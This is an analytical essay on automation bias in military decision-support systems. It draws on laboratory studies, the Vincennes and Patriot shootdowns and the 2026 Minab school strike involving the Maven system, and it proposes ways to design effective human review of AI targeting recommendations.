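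Civilian deaths affected trust the most. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust was 0.31 lower when the technology caused the most civilian deaths than when it caused the fewest, a difference of more than one step on the five-point scale the officers used. Maximum precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision, and international regulation raised it by about 0.1 compared with none. Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with shared control. Whether America's adversaries or its allies also used the technology made no clear difference.

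Lushenko concludes that officers weigh AI on several grounds rather than deferring to it, and cites a 2025 study in which senior British officers considered largely similar factors. The survey is good evidence of what officers want from military AI, but it cannot show how they would treat a particular recommendation. This is partly because the scenarios stated how many people had died, whereas an officer deciding whether to accept advice does not know the outcome yet. Lushenko also notes that the survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

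What people say about a tool can differ sharply from how they use it. Skitka's students thought the aid's instructions were right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. From a questionnaire alone, a researcher might have classed them as slightly too sceptical. Interviews after the event have a related weakness, since Mosier and colleagues found that pilots tended to "remember" cues they had expected but that had not been there. A force that wants to know how its officers use a tool should therefore record what they checked and when they decided, as well as asking them.

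### Why the results differ

Skitka's students followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions, while West Point cadets followed wrong advice only about 8 per cent of the time. Training may explain some of the difference, but the tasks were also very different. The students had to track a target continuously with a joystick, so checking a gauge took attention away from tracking. The cadets judged one aircraft at a time. They also gave an answer before seeing the advice, which probably made them more willing to defend that answer, whereas the students' aid often told them about an event before they had noticed it.

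The accuracy of the advice also matters. In both aircraft surveys the advice was right about half the time, no better than guessing between two answers, so a participant who ignored all of it would have lost nothing on average. Participants who checked the easier cases could see that the advice was often wrong and grow suspicious of it.

A good military tool would fail less often than those in the aircraft experiments, so its users would have less reason to check it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. The experiments may therefore understate how often soldiers would follow a reliable tool's rare mistakes.

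Testing a reliable tool takes many more people or much more time than testing an unreliable one. If a tool is wrong once in 100 recommendations, researchers need about 5,000 recommendations to observe 50 errors. If each cadet assessed ten aircraft, that would take 500 cadets, more than twice as many as in the West Point experiment, and most of them would never see a mistake.

The Israeli results suggest that high stakes can push people away from machine advice. An officer may find it harder to justify killing civilians on the advice of software than on the advice of a colleague. But the Australian trainees were also deciding whether to kill someone, and the labels had no detectable effect in either direction. The trainees could see the person on the screen, while the Israeli participants had to judge intelligence that another person or a machine had assembled.

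Warning people that a system can fail does not reliably make them cautious. Dobos and colleagues suggest that their warning may have led trainees to ignore the labels. Skitka gave students a similar warning, but they still followed most of the wrong instructions. A clear view of the scene and time to look at it may have protected the trainees more than the warning did.

According to a reader's summary on Schneier on Security, Israeli participants who were male, politically conservative or more vengeful towards the adversary were more likely to approve strikes. Testing only volunteers from one college could therefore mislead an armed force about how the system's eventual users will behave. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating their experiment with non-commissioned officers, other services and officers later in their careers.

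### Conditions missing from the military experiments

Participants in a study also know that nobody will die. Another commenter on Schneier on Security contrasted the Israeli results with reports that operators in Gaza approved targets from a system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. The commenter wondered whether participants behaved differently because researchers were watching. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence level commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the operators' approvals may be better evidence of their orders than of automation bias.

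Kahn and colleagues warn that procedures could require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The resulting errors would look like automation bias even if every soldier privately doubted the advice. None of the experiments with military participants tests the effect of such orders. Time limits made the aircraft task harder, but no commander demanded more identifications per hour or criticised a cadet for stopping to check. Researchers could separate the effect of orders from automation bias by giving some participants a quota and others none, while keeping the advice the same.

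The experiments are also short. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and even Skitka's students spent only a little over an hour on the main task. A watch officer may use a tool all night, every night, for months. Fatigue could make the officer check its advice less, while experience of its mistakes could make the officer check more. A single session cannot show which effect would be stronger.

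Military staffs also make decisions in groups whose members differ in rank. The nearest laboratory comparison, the two-person crew at a simulator, is much simpler than a headquarters. Several officers may each assume that another has checked the source. A captain may doubt a wrong recommendation but keep quiet because a colonel has already endorsed it. An experiment on individuals would record the captain's doubt as good judgement, although the headquarters would still follow the recommendation.

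Missing warnings are perhaps the most serious gap, because the laboratory studies found them hard to remedy with either training or a second person. Researchers could test their effect using routing software that normally flags weak bridges. They could give two similar groups of staff the same convoy to plan, one with the software and one without, and remove the software's warning for one weak bridge. If the group with the software sends the convoy over that bridge more often, the difference measures how far its members had stopped checking for themselves.

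## Fatal errors involving decision support: 1988, 2003 and 2026

In 1988 an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. In 2026 a missile strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab. In each case people acted partly on information from software. Unlike the experiments, these cases involved real orders, standing procedures and fear, but they have no control group. Official investigators published findings on the first two. The Pentagon has not released its inquiry into the third, so the public account comes mostly from anonymous sources who spoke to journalists.

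### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The Airbus had taken off for Dubai seven minutes earlier from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. According to a 2024 study of automation bias by Kahn and colleagues, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, a year earlier.

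Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles to them. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis worked correctly and identified a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, while the crew reported a military aircraft descending. They are right about the crew, but their claim about Aegis goes further than the findings of the Navy's 1988 investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty.

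Aegis did not identify the aircraft as an airliner. Its radar measured position, height and speed, but could not distinguish an Airbus from a fighter. The ship also sent out an electronic query, and the airliner automatically replied with a type of code that civilian flights use, although military aircraft can use it too. The ship had labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy", as was its practice for flights leaving Iran. Taken together, the data suggested an airliner, but the crew had to draw that conclusion themselves.

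The crew combined this information wrongly and mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. An operator reported a second code, which the crew associated with F-14s, but the ship's recordings contain no such reply from the airliner. Fogarty's team thought the operator had probably left the equipment set to the distance of Bandar Abbas, so that it picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. A sailor looked for the flight in the list of scheduled airliners and missed it. As the aircraft approached, crew members called out that it was descending, although the recordings show it climbing throughout. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but the captain had heard that an F-14 was diving at the ship and ignoring radio warnings, and he fired. The Americans had sent many of those warnings on a military frequency that airliners do not monitor.

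The display layout made the altitude error more likely. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to read a number on a small separate display, remember it, and compare it with a later reading. Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens.

Researchers still disagree about why the crew reported a descent. Fogarty's report pointed to stress and expectation, which can lead people to unconsciously distort what they see. Later researchers noticed that Aegis had changed the airliner's track number when it merged its data with another ship's, and that the old number then went to an American aircraft descending far away. Anyone who called up the old number would have read that aircraft's altitude instead of the airliner's. This would explain the mistake without any distortion, but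 not the false F-14 code.

Iran Air 655 is therefore a poor example of algorithm aversion, because Aegis made no recommendation for the crew to reject. The crew failed to take in correct data from one display and accepted a misleading reading from another device. Fogarty concluded that Aegis performed as designed, but that design could still have made it hard to see whether an aircraft was climbing.

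Kahn and colleagues describe the Navy as favouring human judgement over automation. Several qualified sailors take part in identifying each contact, and a 1991 training manual warns that the query equipment may be faulty. The manual tells crews who get no correct reply to send as many aircraft as possible to look at the contact. If time is short, they must assume the contact is an enemy. Kahn and colleagues read this as scepticism about machines, but the rule also makes a crew that distrusts its equipment and is running out of time more likely to shoot.

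### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot, the US Army's air defence system, can do almost everything Aegis can. It can identify aircraft automatically, rank threats for an operator to engage, or fire without human input unless an operator stops it. According to Kahn and colleagues, Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default. This makes sense for ballistic missiles, because they arrive within minutes and a slow operator could lose the base.

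On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing the pilot. Between these two incidents, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site.

The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the Tornado, published in 2004, found that Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that class covered many kinds of missile from around the world, rather than those Iraq was likely to fire, and the Tornado met them as it descended towards its base. The aircraft also failed to answer the electronic query, probably because of a fault in its equipment. In the second shootdown, the system misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

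The crew who fired at the Tornado had about a minute to decide. Their screen showed a missile heading for them, they got no reply identifying it as friendly, and they launched in self-defence. According to accounts of the second shootdown, an officer, intending only to prepare, ordered a battery's launchers to be ready in case of attack, but the system was still set to fire automatically and did so.

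The Army had trained its crews to act like this, emphasising rote drills over judgement. Kahn and colleagues describe operators who had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War reinforced that trust. Some of the communications equipment for the battery in Kuwait had also not arrived, so the crew could not see the wider air picture, which would have included the returning Tornado.

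The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It blamed a chain of human and machine failures, and found the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software unsuited to the mission. The design suited a heavy missile attack, but Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same airspace. If each sortie had passed within view of ten batteries, and a battery had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile once in every 100,000 such passes, there would have been about four such mistakes during the war. A crew that meets mostly friendly aircraft therefore needs a much lower false alarm rate than one facing a barrage, or a second source to check identifications against.

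John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied the human side of the shootdowns for the Army. He argued that the operators were nominally in control but had trusted the machine uncritically and so ceded control to it. A person who presses the button whenever the screen shows a missile adds nothing to an automatic system. Hawley put much of the blame on training. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people with the rare, confusing cases, so they need more expertise than before. The Army had instead treated automation as a reason to train them less.

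It is less clear whether the crew that shot down the Tornado showed automation bias. They had a minute to act, no second source of information and a procedure that required them to fire, so they had little to help them recognise a wrong classification. The people who relied on Patriot more than its accuracy warranted were mainly those who had set the broad criteria and made automatic fire the default, months or years before the shootdown.

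### The Maven Smart System

Unlike Aegis and Patriot, which warn of approaching objects, the Maven Smart System helps a headquarters choose targets to attack, most of them stationary. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and Palantir now supplies the main software. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI*, it combines surveillance and intelligence data with other sources. The inputs include satellite and drone images, analysts' reports, the positions of friendly forces and existing records of possible targets.

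Users see all of this on one map. An analyst can nominate a building or vehicle as a target and send it through an electronic queue, where others check it, match it with a weapon and approve or reject it. The system's outputs include detected objects, candidate targets, suggested weapons for them, and the stage each target has reached. Users range from imagery analysts to commanders. NATO bought a version for its headquarters in 2025.

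The best-known figure for the labor Maven saves, that 20 people did work that had taken 2,000, compares a US Army corps in exercises with the targeting staff of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Other things also improved in the two decades between them, and mistakes in an exercise do not have the consequences they have in war. The figure also leaves out the people elsewhere who maintain the records that Maven displays. If those records are poor, 20 people with Maven can process them faster than 2,000 without it, but they have far fewer working hours in which to notice anything odd.

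The war on Iran in 2026 was Maven's largest public test. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026, Newsweek) reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that the system included Anthropic's language model Claude, and that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither article explains whether Claude found new targets or sorted ones already on file, which matters a good deal for what happened in Minab.

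A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. That rate shows how little delay the campaign allowed for, but not how long anyone spent on each target, because many people worked in parallel and much of the preparation came earlier. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. By July the admiral in charge of the campaign had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but the war was still going on in November.

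### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. That count comes from a reconstruction of the attack by the Associated Press (2026), while later reporting refers to two Tomahawk cruise missiles. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible and traced the error to outdated data. On the same day, The Washington Post (2026) cited an official and a person familiar with the targeting who supported that account.

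Reported death tolls range from 156 to 182, and the number of children varies proportionally more, from about 120 to 168. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026) reports that Iranian state media gave 168 children and 14 adults. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths. O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children. A letter from members of the U.S. Senate (2026) cites reports of at least 175, including about 120 children.

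The missiles seem to have hit their intended targets. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) concludes that the school was probably hit as part of a precision strike on the military complex next door. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres. A single stray missile would not leave that pattern, which fits a strike on a list of buildings all believed to belong to the base.

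### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building had once been part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps' navy. In 2013 the school and the base still shared a compound. By 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which summarises a CNN report of 7 July. Reuters found that the school also had a website and years of activity online. Anyone who looked up the location could have learned from public sources that it was a school.

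The Decoder, relaying the Los Angeles Times, reports that in 2019 an analyst noticed the changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops targets, so the note never reached the commanders. Others reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry. The accounts of this note may all come from the same reporting, since The Decoder also describes the Defense Intelligence Agency answering Bloomberg's questions about it. The New Arab's summary of CNN gives some support, citing a source who describes a separate surveillance tool that detected the changes but did not pass them on.

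That official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late. The Decoder reports that congressional auditors criticised the system in 2020, and that target data used in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. The fault in Minab's record was therefore a familiar one that existed before the Pentagon introduced Maven. A second U.S. Senate (2026) letter, sent on 24 July, refers to officials' statements that the outdated information came from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs both databases.

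The age of the imagery may not fully explain the error. The New York Times reportedly found that the military had used seven-year-old imagery, which would be from about 2019. Bloomberg describes a 2018 satellite image that already showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. If both reports are right, the imagery the military used also showed a school, and nobody who approved the target looked at it closely.

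### Warnings, haste and missing staff

CNN's report of 7 July contains the most serious allegation against the commanders. Three sources said that the target databases showed users warnings that intelligence on sites in Iran was badly out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed them and approved the strikes. Two of the sources gave the reason as "expediency", as CNN recalled in a later article.

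In a fuller summary of the report published by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, 袁 (2026) writes that Pentagon leaders pressed subordinates for targets in the last days before the war and for weeks afterwards. The staff had no time to update every record, so they started with missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that threatened American forces most directly. Many lower-priority records, including the one for Minab, were not updated.

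Updating the launcher records first was reasonable, because a launcher moves and can kill people the same day. But the staff reportedly left the records they had not reached on the list. A naval compound would have been in the same place a week later. By postponing the strike on it, the attackers would have lost some surprise, which might matter for the ships and people there, but hardly for a building that had been a school for years.

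None of these accounts gives the number of records that carried a warning. If only a few did, bypassing the warnings was reckless. If almost every target in Iran carried the same warning, staff could not have used it to identify the entries most likely to be wrong and may have come to treat it as a formality, though commanders could still have inferred from it that the list as a whole needed work.

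Another available check was target vetting, an optional procedure in which intelligence staff confirm that the information behind a target is accurate. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone requested it for Minab. A former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable that a commander would skip it on the first day of a campaign. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, said there was no excuse for a command that did not verify its intelligence. He also said targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, so much that he could barely find people for it in 2017.

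The Pentagon had recently cut the staff who worked on preventing civilian harm. In 2022 it launched a programme that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, and it ended the programme in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). Bloomberg reported the size of the staff cuts in a September 2026 investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the unreleased inquiry. According to a summary in a partisan newsletter, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), staff fell by about 90 per cent across the department, to fewer than 20 people. The team at Central Command, which ran the war, went from ten people to one. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site.

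If a specialist needs 15 minutes to compare a target with a recent satellite image and search for it online, checking a thousand targets takes 250 hours. Ten people could finish in about three working days, but one person would need more than six weeks. Current and former officials told Allam that the abandoned programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths over the past year. They cannot prove this for Minab, but at 15 minutes per target, a team of the old size could probably have checked every first-day target before the war if it had received the list.

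### What Maven contributed

Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's report lists outdated intelligence, the staff cuts and over-reliance on AI as contributing factors, although its headline presents AI as the cause. According to the summary, Maven helped staff build and vet target lists in minutes rather than hours. Some people at Central Command reportedly expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not.

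Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. This is a fair account of what a supplier can control, if the contract did not ask it to check the intelligence. It also means that some users and Palantir had different ideas of what the software did. Each side thought the other was checking the intelligence, so nobody did. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target.

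EconoTimes cites Bloomberg for the stronger claim that Maven recommended the school site as a target. The July letter to the Pentagon refers instead to preselected lists of verified targets, and Newswav reports that officials had been developing targets in Iran for several years. The accounts are compatible if Maven drew the site from an existing list and ranked it for attack. In that case, Maven would have repeated an earlier human error rather than made a new one. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but he did not claim to have seen the inquiry.

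### Whether automation bias explains the strike

Stale data and haste could explain the strike without automation bias. The record was wrong before any AI system processed it. The databases flagged it for checking, and people with the authority to delay chose not to. They therefore overrode a machine's warning instead of deferring to the machine. The former officials O'Connor interviewed thought that the AI systems had largely worked as designed, but that the people around them could not keep up.

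An earlier accident supports this view. In 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American bombers struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. American officials said they had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency, and that their databases still listed the embassy at its old address. China has never fully accepted this explanation. If it is true, an incorrect database and a weak review were enough to destroy the wrong building without any AI involved.

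The main evidence on the other side is the report that some staff expected Maven to flag bad intelligence. If they checked less because they were counting on an alert, they made an error of omission, the form of automation bias that training failed to reduce in the laboratory. The two explanations may apply to different people, since a commander can knowingly skip a warning while an analyst assumes the software would have caught any serious error.

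Maven's speed could also have caused harm without biasing anyone. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions nobody challenged, and that AI that copies existing tasks can speed up such errors. With slower tools, the staff might have struck only 200 targets on the first day. They would probably have started with the launchers and reached the compound in Minab later, perhaps after someone had updated its entry.

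On the public evidence, the outdated record and the bypassed warnings are enough to explain the strike, and several outlets and sources support both. The claim that staff relied too much on Maven comes from officials whose findings are public only through one investigation and summaries of it. The claim describes an expectation rather than a check that somebody skipped. Maven's logs could settle much of this, because they should show whether the screen displayed the age of the record, who opened the entry, how long they spent on it and whether anyone dismissed an alert. Comparing how thoroughly the same command checked its targets before and after it had Maven would be even more informative.

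The Pentagon has not published anything that would allow this. CNN reported in July that the military had completed two stages of its standard damage assessment within a week of the strike, but had not ordered the third, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Central Command received the findings of an independent investigation in April. One official told CNN that the investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that the delay came from examining failures going back years. CNN's other sources said Central Command had restricted the interviews to a handful of officers, so that commanders still launching strikes could not learn from them. Officials told Bloomberg that by September the report had been almost complete for months. It had still not been released on 26 November, according to O'Connor.

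### Lavender and Gospel

Israel's use of targeting software in Gaza has caused a similar dispute, with even less documentation. In 2023 and 2024 two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, described two systems: Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender, which rates people. Citing Israeli intelligence officers, they reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army accepted its results early in the war although a sample check had found about 10 per cent of them wrong. If both figures are right, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake.

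The Israeli army replied that it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, not a list of people to attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The officers' reports of checks lasting about 20 seconds contradict the claim of independent examination. Records of how often analysts rejected a name would be the most direct evidence of whether they examined targets independently, because analysts who did so should have rejected roughly the one in ten names that were wrong. The army has not released those records.

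If the reporting on Lavender is accurate, commanders had measured its error rate and accepted it. In the Minab case, nobody appears to have measured how many of the old records on Iran were wrong.

### Comparing the causes

The crew of the Vincennes overlooked correct information. The Army trusted Patriot's settings in a war they were badly suited to. In Minab, a series of people passed on a record that none of them had verified. Fixing one of these errors would not necessarily have prevented the others, as the table shows.

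| Change | Iran Air 655 | Patriot shootdowns | Minab school |
|---|---|---|---|
| People give more weight to the machine's data | Might have helped, if they had read the altitude correctly | No help, because the classification was wrong | No help, because the record was wrong |
| A person must approve the attack | Already required | Already happened with the Tornado | Reportedly already happened |
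| Someone compares the data with a second source | The flight schedule or a nearby ship could have corrected the crew | A link to headquarters could have identified the Tornado | A recent image or the school's website would have shown the error |

Human approval had little effect in any of the three cases because the person approving had the same wrong information as everyone else. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. They also need other evidence to check it against. An officer on the Vincennes suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, but had no evidence to counter the reported F-14 code. The commander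 of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had judged the aircraft to be no threat, but that judgement did not reach the Vincennes's captain in time to matter.

The time available to recheck the target differed greatly. The crew in Kuwait had about a minute, and the crew of the Vincennes had less than seven minutes. The analyst's note about Minab had been on file for about seven years when the missiles hit, and the United States had chosen the day the war would start.

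## Setting the human check and deciding whether to field a tool

A person reportedly approved the strike on the school in Minab using the same outdated record that everyone else had. Before a headquarters uses a decision support system, it has to settle which decisions the tool may inform, who may reject its advice, what independent information that person will see, how long they will have to review it, and who will answer for the result. It then has to test whether this human check works.

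### Which decisions, and whose

The right check depends on the decision. Here are invented rules for three tools:

| | Seven-year officer forecast | Convoy schedule | Target recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may reject it | Any planner | Transport staff | Any reviewer, with only the commander able to reinstate it |
| Independent information | Actual losses each month | A driver's or engineer's report on the route | A recent image and public sources |
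| Time for the check | Weeks | An hour | Days for a building, minutes for an incoming threat |
| Who answers for the result | Head of personnel planning | Head of the transport staff | Commander who approves the strike |

A headquarters can also use a tool for one part of a decision and exclude it from another. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides targeting support into legal qualification (roughly, deciding what kinds of people and objects a force may lawfully attack), classification (judging whether a particular one is of that kind), and identification or location (finding it). A commander might let software find vehicles in drone video but have people judge whether the driver is a fighter. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, warn that such limits can erode. They argue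 that people wrongly consider decision support harmless because it only assists, while Israel's reported use of it includes selecting and nominating targets.

Rejecting a tool's advice should take no more effort than accepting it. If approval takes one click and rejection takes a ten-minute form, a tired reviewer has a reason to approve. Junior reviewers should also record their verdicts before they see a senior officer's, so that a captain who doubts the advice doesn't drop the objection because a colonel approved it.

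Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to name one person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. An inquiry would then know whom to question first. That person might not check more carefully, however, since researchers who tried to make pilots feel accountable for their use of automation found no significant effect. The approving commander also has little control over the settings, which misled the Patriot crews, or the data, which were wrong at Minab. A headquarters should therefore name someone to answer for the data and someone for the settings, as well as the person who approves the strike.

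### How long reviewers have

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations in 24 hours and ten reviewers are always on duty, which takes 30 people working eight-hour shifts. This gives 14,400 reviewer-minutes a day, or 14.4 for each recommendation. If 2 per cent of the recommendations are wrong, there are 20 errors. Reviewers who catch 80 per cent of them miss four. If they rush and catch only 40 per cent, they miss twelve.

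| Arrangement | Minutes per check | Errors each reviewer catches | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer per recommendation | 14.4 | 80% | 4 |
| One reviewer, working in haste | Under 14.4 | 40% | 12 |
| Two independent reviewers, with twice the staff | 14.4 | 80% | 0.8 on average |
| Two independent reviewers, same staff | 7.2 | 60% | 3.2 |
| Two independent reviewers, same staff | 7.2 | 40% | 7.2 |

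Adding a second check without adding staff halves the time for each check, so it helps only if a reviewer with half the time still catches more than about 55 per cent of the errors. Reviewers also have less time than the average during busy periods. If half the recommendations arrive within four hours, a single reviewer has 4.8 minutes for each.

A headquarters can make better use of the same staff by having them spend longer on recommendations where mistakes would do the most harm. If 900 of the recommendations concern routine resupply and 100 concern airstrikes, giving five minutes to each resupply recommendation leaves 99 minutes for each strike. The headquarters can also limit how many recommendations the tool produces. If a proper check takes half an hour, ten reviewers can complete 480 checks a day, and a commander who wants to act on 1,000 recommendations has to find more reviewers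 or accept more errors.

### What makes a second check independent

The fall from four errors to 0.8 assumes that the second reviewer is as likely to catch the errors the first one missed as any others. Suppose all four missed errors come from old database entries that look complete. A second or third reviewer who uses the same database will miss them too.

Something like this seems to have happened before the Minab strike. According to Just Security, officers reportedly did not check the coordinates against current imagery. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* argues that without this check, reviewers would have had little reason to doubt the target.

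Sources that look independent can share an origin. Three intelligence summaries may all rely on one informant, and a second language model given the same documents as the first will probably accept the same false statement. Reviewers have to trace each claim back to whoever saw or recorded what it describes.

Including people with a different job can also make a check more independent. Human Rights Watch (2026) pointed out after the strike that US forces had in recent years used several intelligence sources and teams that advised on the civilian environment. A civilian-harm specialist looks for features such as playgrounds, which an analyst looking for signs of a naval base could miss.

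A headquarters can measure how independent two reviewers are by giving them the same 200 deliberately faulty recommendations and keeping them from conferring. If each misses 40 and they are independent, they should have about eight misses in common. If they have 30 in common, the second reviewer is catching only a quarter of what the first let through, and the headquarters needs a different source of information more than another reviewer.

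### Remedies for misplaced reliance

Reviewers who have to reach their own answer before they see the tool's have something to compare it with. The West Point cadets answered first and seldom followed wrong advice, but this is weak evidence that answering first helps, because no comparison group of cadets saw the advice first. Answering first also uses up most of the time the tool was meant to save, and people who have committed to a wrong answer may then reject a good correction. A headquarters could therefore require it only for a random sample of cases. If reviewers spend an hour on each of 50 of the 1,000 cases without the tool, they still have 12 minutes for each of the others, and the headquarters learns how well its staff would do without the tool.

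Showing the age and source of the data takes little effort. An article in *JUSTICE*, a legal journal, describes Israeli practice as requiring the commander to start from the sensor data, the dates of the images and the intercepted communications, then add professional judgement. The display has to show the date the target was last observed, because someone may have corrected the spelling in its record last month although nobody has looked at the building since 2019.

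Before Minab, commanders reportedly bypassed warnings that the intelligence was old, so displaying a warning was not enough. A stronger safeguard would stop a target record from moving forward until someone attaches a recent image. The age limit for that image should be much shorter for a missile launcher than for a building. If the rule stops nearly every record, commanders will demand a way around it.

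Explanations of a tool's output are popular, but the evidence that they help is weak. They made participants in the Israeli experiments more willing to act on machine-generated intelligence, but a pooled analysis of 106 experiments, covered below, found no significant benefit from them. A link to the original image probably helps reviewers more than a paragraph arguing that the image shows a base.

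General training about automation bias only partly worked in laboratory experiments. Practice on the tool's own past mistakes seems more promising, because it teaches reviewers which recommendations to doubt. Britain's defence laboratory has also commissioned fiction about future threats, including a story in which over-eager commanders experimenting with AI break the rules of war. Officers may well remember the story, but only a test would show whether reading it makes them check a tool's recommendations more.

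Planting errors in ordinary work would provide that test. Airport security services already do this by inserting images of weapons into scans of real bags. In the invented headquarters, 20 planted errors a day would take up 2 per cent of the reviewers' time and, after a week, would measure their catch rate to within about seven percentage points. The planted errors have to resemble real faults, including missing warnings. They are also dangerous, because a false target that a reviewer misses could be passed to a weapon. The software therefore has to remove it automatically after the review, and testers have to try to defeat that safeguard before anyone relies on it.

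Moving reviewers to other work during a shift should reduce the effects of fatigue. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like dial for rare double jumps of the hand, and found that they missed noticeably more after the first half hour. Rotating reviewers between regions, however, would lose the local knowledge that helps them recognise an odd building. No published military experiment has followed reviewers for long enough to find how often to rotate them.

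### Whether people and AI do better together

Adding a human check does not always improve decisions. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses came in decision tasks, while combinations did significantly better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text.

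How much people and AI gained from working together depended partly on which was better at the task alone. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 69 per cent. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. People who are better at a task than the AI are probably also better at knowing when to overrule it. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and models have improved greatly since then, so there may now be more military tasks where the AI does better alone, as it did with the hotel reviews.

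The same thing can happen in the invented headquarters. Suppose its reviewers catch 16 of the 20 errors but also reject 5 per cent of the 980 good recommendations. They make 53 mistakes a day by accepting four bad recommendations and rejecting 49 good ones, whereas someone who accepted everything would make 20. The check is still worthwhile if acting on a wrong recommendation does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Bombing a school certainly does that much more harm than delaying a strike on a warehouse. The difference may be smaller when choosing which of two lorries carries the tents, so a headquarters could let the software make those choices and check only a sample.

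### Smaller headquarters

If software does more of the staff's work, commanders will want fewer staff. A smaller headquarters can disperse more easily and gives off fewer radio signals for an enemy to find. Richards and Arrington argue for cutting the staff who produce information while keeping most of those who coordinate it and answer for it. They would start with the running estimate, the assessment that each staff section continually updates for its own area, such as fuel or enemy strength.

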